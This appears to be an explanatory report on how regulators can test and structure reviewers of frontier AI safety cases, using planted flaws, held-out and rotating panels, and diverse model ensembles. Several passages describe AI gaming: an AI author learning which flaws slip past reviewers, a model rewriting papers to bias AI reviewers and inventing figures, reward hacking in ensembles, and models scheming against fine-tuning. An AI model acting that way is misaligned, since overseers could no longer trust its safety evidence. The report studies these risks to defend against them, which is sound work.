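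Most of the evidence about current AI reviewers comes from scientific papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), each planted error undermined one of a paper's main claims. The best model, GPT-5, located 39.1% of these errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. In Litvak's test, the best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, while all eleven systems together caught 93. Running the same model several times did not uncover more errors, so a regulator would probably gain more from adding a different model than from repeating a review.

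Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. Skepthical, which the researchers had built, did best on astrophysics. It uses software to check mathematics and calculations, and it has to read the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could also run calculations but did not have to.

| Errors found in astrophysics papers | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Claude Code with detailed instructions |
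|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations | 47% | 18% | 27% |
| Wrong or inconsistent numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Faulty mathematics | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| General issues, such as contradictions | 82% | 73% | 56% |
| All errors | 71% | 61% | 61% |

A safety case depends on its supporting documents much as a paper depends on its citations, so the first row is the most worrying for a regulator. Making the reviewer open the cited papers seems to have helped a lot in astrophysics. It gave no advantage in machine learning, possibly because that literature was already in the models' training data. A company's internal test reports are unlikely to be there.

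The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models trained specially for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. A regulator therefore can't assume that a product sold as an AI reviewer reviews well. Newer models have come out since these tests, so a regulator should run its own test on the model it plans to use.

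AI reviewers can also find errors simply by making many comments. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were justified. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the objections to clean papers and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems.

These benchmarks count errors found instead of papers accepted, so they don't give a false acceptance rate. Nobody appears to have published a planted-flaw test of human or model reviewers on frontier AI safety cases. DeepMind's published case is an obvious candidate for the first such test, but somebody would have to repair the gaps its reviewers found before using it as a clean original.

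### Where the test can mislead

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models quickly found nearly all of them, and harder ones took several attempts. A regulator can try out the planted flaws on a few reviewers first and replace any that everybody catches. It can also restore a real mistake that a safety case's authors have corrected.

Even then, good results prove less than bad ones. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) makes this point about a test that used altered research papers. A reviewer whose output doesn't change when someone breaks a paper's logic will also fail on real papers, but a reviewer who passes the test may still do badly on them. A regulator should therefore assume that its actual false acceptance rate is higher than the measured one.

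The "clean" cases may also have flaws. The attackers in Larch's original safety case wrote only in English, yet the case could easily have passed for clean. Suppose that six of the 60 clean cases in the earlier calculation were unsound. If the reviewers rejected those six, they accepted all 54 sound cases and 15 of the 66 unsound ones, and the true ratio is 4.4 instead of 3.6. If they accepted all six, the true ratio is 2.8.

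The remedy is to have experts examine every serious objection to a clean case before counting it as a mistake, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with a panel of AI judges. The experts should also examine some of the clean cases that drew no objections, because otherwise the corrections can only raise the reviewers' scores.

Reviewers may notice that they are being tested, but this may matter less for people than one would expect. One group in Godlee's trial did not know it was part of a study, and the trial found no significant differences in performance between groups. A regulator can tell its reviewers that test cases will appear from time to time without saying which, and afterward ask them which cases they suspected.

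AI reviewers may recognize a published document or notice that someone has altered it. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after every model's training cutoff. Regulators should likewise use recent, unpublished cases and keep the flawed copies private. Litvak published all 100 errors, even though this would make them useless for future tests, because anyone can repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

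An AI author can also learn from the results which flaws get through. If a developer finds out that reviewers caught every irrelevant test but overlooked half of the missing hazards, a model trained on that information could learn to leave hazards out. The regulator should give detailed results only to the reviewers, publish only the overall rates, and write new flaws for each round. These steps help only partly, because an author can gradually learn much the same thing from ordinary verdicts on its real cases.

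### Keeping flawed copies out of real decisions

A regulator's acceptance of a test case may lead directly to a license, whereas a journal can decline to print a test paper. A custodian from outside the review team should therefore keep a list of every test case, with a digital fingerprint of each file. No acceptance should take effect until the custodian has confirmed that the accepted file is identical to the one the developer submitted. After the reviewers reach a verdict on a test case, the custodian should tell them it was a test and remove the flawed copy from every system that holds it.

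A regulator should get a developer's permission before planting flaws in a copy of its safety case, because a leaked copy could make the developer's product look dangerous. The creators of a training course described in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* asked the original authors for permission before adding ten errors to each paper. Changing the company and product names also helps protect the developer, but there are so few frontier AI developers that reviewers may guess whose case it is.

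Reviewers must also treat every case as real, since someone who dismisses a serious flaw as "probably a test" could let a dangerous system through. The custodian should not answer questions about a case until the verdict is final. But if a reviewer finds a genuine flaw in the clean version of a case for a system already in use, the custodian must tell the operator at once, even if this spoils the test.

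## Held-out and rotating reviewers

Even if a regulator keeps its planted flaws secret, authors gradually learn from its ordinary verdicts what its reviewers let through. Each time authors adapt, the reviewers' acceptance becomes weaker evidence that a safety argument is sound, even though the reviewers are as competent as before.

### What happens to reused test data

Data scientists have the same problem when they test a model. They fit the model to one set of examples, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the holdout set. The first measurement is fair, but if they adjust the model after seeing the result and test it on the holdout set again, the model starts to fit that set's quirks.

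*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 20,000 generated examples. Each had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model could be right about new examples more than half the time. The researchers used half of the examples as a holdout set, first to confirm which variables seemed related to the label and then to test a model built from 500 of those variables. The model's measured accuracy was over 63%.

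The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls access to the holdout set. For each query, it compares the results on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns only the training result, which the data scientist already has. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment, Thresholdout eliminated the false accuracy.

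Machine learning competitions show how people can exploit the scores they receive. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, computes its public leaderboard from one part of the test data and the final ranking from the rest. It also limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works despite these measures. A participant repeatedly submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combination does well on the public leaderboard but no better than guessing on the data used for the final ranking.

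With k submissions and n public test examples, the attack inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(k/n), so 100 times as many submissions produce ten times the inflation. Rounding scores helps little. With 4,000 test examples, even rounding to the nearest 1.6 percentage points would not stop the attack.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With k submissions and n held-out examples, its worst-case error grows in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.4.

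Ordinary competitors do much less damage than this attack. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest. They suggest that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. A human author who glances at a rejection and moves on may likewise learn little about the reviewers, but a training algorithm that uses every verdict is closer to the attacker.

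Authors can also pool what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A regulator should therefore count submissions by developer rather than by team or product, and include any consultants who write cases for several developers.

### How much a verdict gives away

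Dwork and colleagues also give a limit on the harm feedback can do. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it can have at most 2ᵏ values and so lead the author to at most 2ᵏ different next submissions.

To apply this to safety cases, suppose a regulator draws a panel at random from a large pool of reviewers. Let β be the chance that the panel would accept any particular unsound case written without feedback. The chance that it accepts the author's next unsound case is then at most 2ᵏ × β. The table assumes β is 1%.

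| Feedback the author has received | Possible histories | Highest chance that the next unsound case passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| Five verdicts, from a panel that stops after two rejections | 6 | 6% |
| Five verdicts, with no such limit | 32 | 32% |
| Five scores from 1 to 10 | 100,000 | No useful limit |

A page of written comments carries more than a thousand bits, so the formula offers no protection once reviewers explain their verdicts. Verdicts alone reveal much less, especially about a single case. If an author resubmits a case until the panel accepts it, every earlier verdict was a rejection, so the author could have planned each resubmission in advance. Its chance of getting an unsound case through in five attempts is at most 5β. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) relies on the same advantage by giving data scientists only yes-or-no answers.

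These figures are upper limits, not predictions, and a 1% false acceptance rate is optimistic. For reviewers who accept 20% of unsound cases, the limit exceeds 100% after three verdicts. A regulator can therefore use the formula to compare kinds of feedback, but not to predict how long a real panel will last. Reviewers have an advantage over test data because they can change the questions they ask.

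### Working reviewers and a held-out panel

An author who hears only "rejected" can't fix a real flaw. A regulator can provide useful feedback by dividing its reviewers into two groups. Working reviewers comment on drafts and help the author improve the case. A held-out panel reads the final version without seeing the drafts or comments, and sends its verdicts to a custodian. The custodian withholds the verdicts from both the author and the working reviewers, who could pass on hints unintentionally.

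If the held-out panel finds a dangerous flaw that the working reviewers missed, the regulator can't approve the system just to protect the panel's secrecy. It can instead use a limited budget for disclosures, as in Thresholdout. When the two groups agree, the author hears only from the working reviewers. When the panel finds a serious flaw that they missed, the regulator tells the author about it, and the panel members who found it become working reviewers. Each disclosure uses up part of the panel, so the regulator needs replacements ready.

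The regulator also needs a schedule for replacing reviewers who haven't been used up in this way. Suppose each developer has six working reviewers and six held-out ones. Every six months, two working reviewers leave, two held-out reviewers take their places, and two newcomers join the held-out panel. Each person spends 18 months in each role before they stop reviewing that developer's cases. Working reviewers never return to the held-out panel, because the author has already seen their comments.

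The last part of the arrangement is a cap on resubmissions. A developer might get three attempts per case, and another only after changing the system or running a new test. Without a cap, it could keep rewording the same evidence until a reviewer missed the flaw. Nobody appears to have tried the whole arrangement on safety cases, so the numbers here are only a starting point.

### The experience with financial auditors

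Financial regulators have used rotation for decades to keep auditors from getting too close to their clients. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years. EU rules go further and generally require listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. A new auditor has no earlier judgments to defend and may notice something the previous one had stopped questioning.

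The main drawback of rotation is the loss of knowledge about the client. In a 2003 study for Congress, the US General Accounting Office reported that nearly all the largest audit firms expected first-year audits under compulsory rotation to cost over 20% more than later ones. It concluded that rotating firms might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but research on fraud also gives some reason for caution. In 2004, Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's tenure, with no evidence that it was more likely after a long tenure.

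But most of the auditor changes in that study were voluntary, and a company in trouble may be more likely to change its auditor, so the result can't show that compulsory rotation causes fraud to go unnoticed. It does suggest replacing safety reviewers a few at a time, so that four of the six working reviewers always know the system. The regulator should also control the timing, because a developer that can choose when to change its auditor, as the Illinois law seems to allow, can get rid of a reviewer who asks difficult questions.

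### How to read a gap between the two groups

Suppose the working reviewers accept 90 of 100 final cases, and the held-out panel accepts 62 of the same cases. The 28-point gap shows that the two groups judge the cases differently, but not which group is right, because very different situations could produce the same totals.

| | Working reviewers too lenient | Held-out panel too strict |
|---|---|---|
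| Sound cases among the 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Working reviewers accept | 59 sound, 31 unsound | 88 sound, 2 unsound |
| Held-out panel accepts | 54 sound, 8 unsound | 60 sound, 2 unsound |
| Working reviewers' likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Held-out panel's likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 3.3 |

In the left column, the author has learned to satisfy the working reviewers. In the right column, the working reviewers understand the systems better, and the panel rejects good cases because it has had less time or less background. Planted flaws can help distinguish these situations, since the regulator knows that the cases containing them are unsound.

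It also helps to know how the gap has changed over time. Suppose the working reviewers accepted 68% of cases and the panel accepted 60% before the developer began training its AI author on the working reviewers' verdicts. Since then, the working reviewers' rate has risen by 22 points and the panel's by only 2. If the cases had become that much sounder, the panel's rate should have risen more. A regulator should therefore start its held-out panel before the author starts to adapt, so that it has a baseline.

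With few cases, a gap between the groups could also be due to chance. If the groups had read only ten cases, the working reviewers might have accepted nine and the panel six. Even if they disagreed on only three cases, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. A small gap isn't reassuring either, because both groups may have missed the same flaws.

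### Do the gains carry over to new reviewers?

A held-out panel can reveal gaming only if the tricks that persuade the working reviewers are less effective on the panel. The closest recent experiment comes from scientific peer review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had a language model rewrite each one to raise its score. The model received the paper and an AI review of it but could not run new experiments. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

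The researchers tried all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. One set of instructions told the model to subtly bias AI reviewers, while the other three only asked it to address the review and get a higher score.

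In a sample of 60 rewritten papers, the added words included 78% more hedging words, such as "may", than the removed words did, and 45% more emphatic ones, such as "robust". The researchers also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another had gained a theorem without a proof.

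The gain carried over at least partly between model families. Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, but their rewrites also raised scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though generally by less than scores from OpenAI's models. However, the rewriting model had seen an AI review of each paper, possibly from the same model that later scored the rewrite, so this was not a clean test of held-out reviewers. The experiment also didn't show whether human reviewers would have preferred the rewrites. To test this more cleanly, researchers could show the rewriting model one reviewer's comments, then have people and unrelated models score the original and the rewrite.

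An older experiment on reward models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), separates the reviewers more cleanly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google trained five language models from scratch on the same kind of text, varying only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, it rated its choice higher than the other reward models did. Those built on the same language model also overrated the choice, while those built on a different one rated it significantly lower. A held-out AI reviewer that shares its base model with a working reviewer would therefore underestimate how much the working reviewer is being gamed.

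People may also fall for tricks developed on models, as El and Zou's sales pitches showed. A gap between working and held-out reviewers may therefore show only the gaming that doesn't work on the held-out reviewers.

### Panels that share their mistakes

Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by averaging the scores of ensembles of five reward models. On a summarization task, their largest ensemble built on different language models produced summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when all five shared a language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

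None of the ensembles eliminated the gaming. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers included lists, compared with about 8% of the answers people had preferred. Summaries doubled in length. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so averaging could not remove them. Coste and colleagues had reported more positive results earlier in 2023, arguing from synthetic preference data that ensembles effectively mitigate the problem.

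Newer work shows how quickly extra judges stop helping when their errors are correlated. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four reward models was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that level 100 judges would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

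They also prove that a panel's scores can't reveal an error all its members share. Suppose every judge overrates a case by two points because of its confident tone. Their scores would match those of accurate judges reading a case that really is two points better. Disagreement within a panel reveals only the errors its members don't share, so unanimous acceptance may mean that the case is sound or that every judge made the same error. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a new test of the system.

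In a small test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab had five reward models score 32 attempts at each problem. Averaging the scores picked the right answer 2.8 percentage points more often, on average, than using a single reward model. More elaborate weightings did no better than a plain average. The model attempting the problems solved only 3% of them, so the result may not hold for stronger models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that, in theory, larger ensembles approach the best achievable result if their members' errors are independent and unbiased, but models tuned from the same base may share errors that averaging can't remove.

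### Fifty copies of one model

One proposal for assessing safety cases relies on a panel with very little independence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Its experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if they largely agreed. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed less between rounds.

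The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. They then had it estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters to a published safety case template would hold. The template argues that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

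For seven of the defeaters, the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten repeats of the process, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 points.

Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose judgments are hard to reproduce. It is useful for noticing when new evidence changes an estimate. But copies of one model will agree just as readily when the model is wrong, and assigning them different roles gives them no new information. Nobody knows whether the eight defeaters hold, so the estimates can't be checked. The seven similar figures may mean that the panel could hardly tell those defeaters apart. Barrett and colleagues themselves suggest adding human experts.

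### Choosing reviewers an author cannot predict

A regulator can make its reviewers harder to predict by mixing model families, combining people with models, or hiding how it scores cases.

Mixing model families is easy, and the experiment with Google's reward models suggests that differences in base training matter more than differences in later tuning. But models from different companies have a lot in common. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same papers, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. Some of that agreement could reflect the papers' real quality, but the models' comments were also more alike. AI comments on a paper's weaknesses averaged 0.84 on a measure of textual similarity that runs up to 1, while human comments averaged 0.66.

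The two models followed the same detailed instructions, which probably made their reviews more similar. Among 75,800 actual reviews for the conference, AI-written reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.486 against 0.467). A regulator that mixes models should therefore also vary their instructions, for example by telling one to look for missing hazards and another to compare every number with its source.

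Combining people with models seems more promising because they disagree more. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, the correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15. For 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, average human scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones with an area under the curve of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for AI scores and 0.88 for both together. These figures overstate the value of the reviews, because the decision-makers had read the reviews and because averaging more reviews reduces noise whoever wrote them. The figures also measure agreement with the conference's decisions, not whether the papers were sound.

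Hiding the scoring rule is a problem for honest developers, who need to know what standard their case must meet, and for outsiders, who need to be able to check how a regulator uses AI. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the instructions and model versions of any AI tools they use in reviews. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Kaggle's participants never saw the correct answers, but the scores were enough for the attack to work.

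The regulator can publish the standard, including its definition of unacceptable risk, while keeping secret which reviewers will read a case, which evidence they will check in depth and which AI models they will use. It can show these details to an outside auditor immediately and publish them once it has stopped using them. An AI model that anyone can buy makes a poor held-out reviewer even if the regulator hides its name, because an author can test drafts on every major model in advance.

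Combining people with models is probably the best of the three options, but it depends on the scarcest resource, people who understand both frontier AI and safety cases. These people often publish their views, so an AI author may have learned their preferences from its training data before they review anything. They also tend to have read the same papers and worked for the same few organizations, so new reviewers may share the blind spots of those they replace.

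A regulator can manage with fewer experts by sending only some cases to the held-out panel. If it receives one case a week and three panel members each spend two weeks on every fifth case, the panel needs about 62 weeks of work a year, or a little more than one full-time person. Reviewing every case as thoroughly as DeepMind's would take about 17 full-time people. The author must not know which cases the panel will read. Recruiting some members from outside AI, such as a chemist for Larch or an accident investigator, would also help, because they are less likely to share the assumptions of the case's authors.
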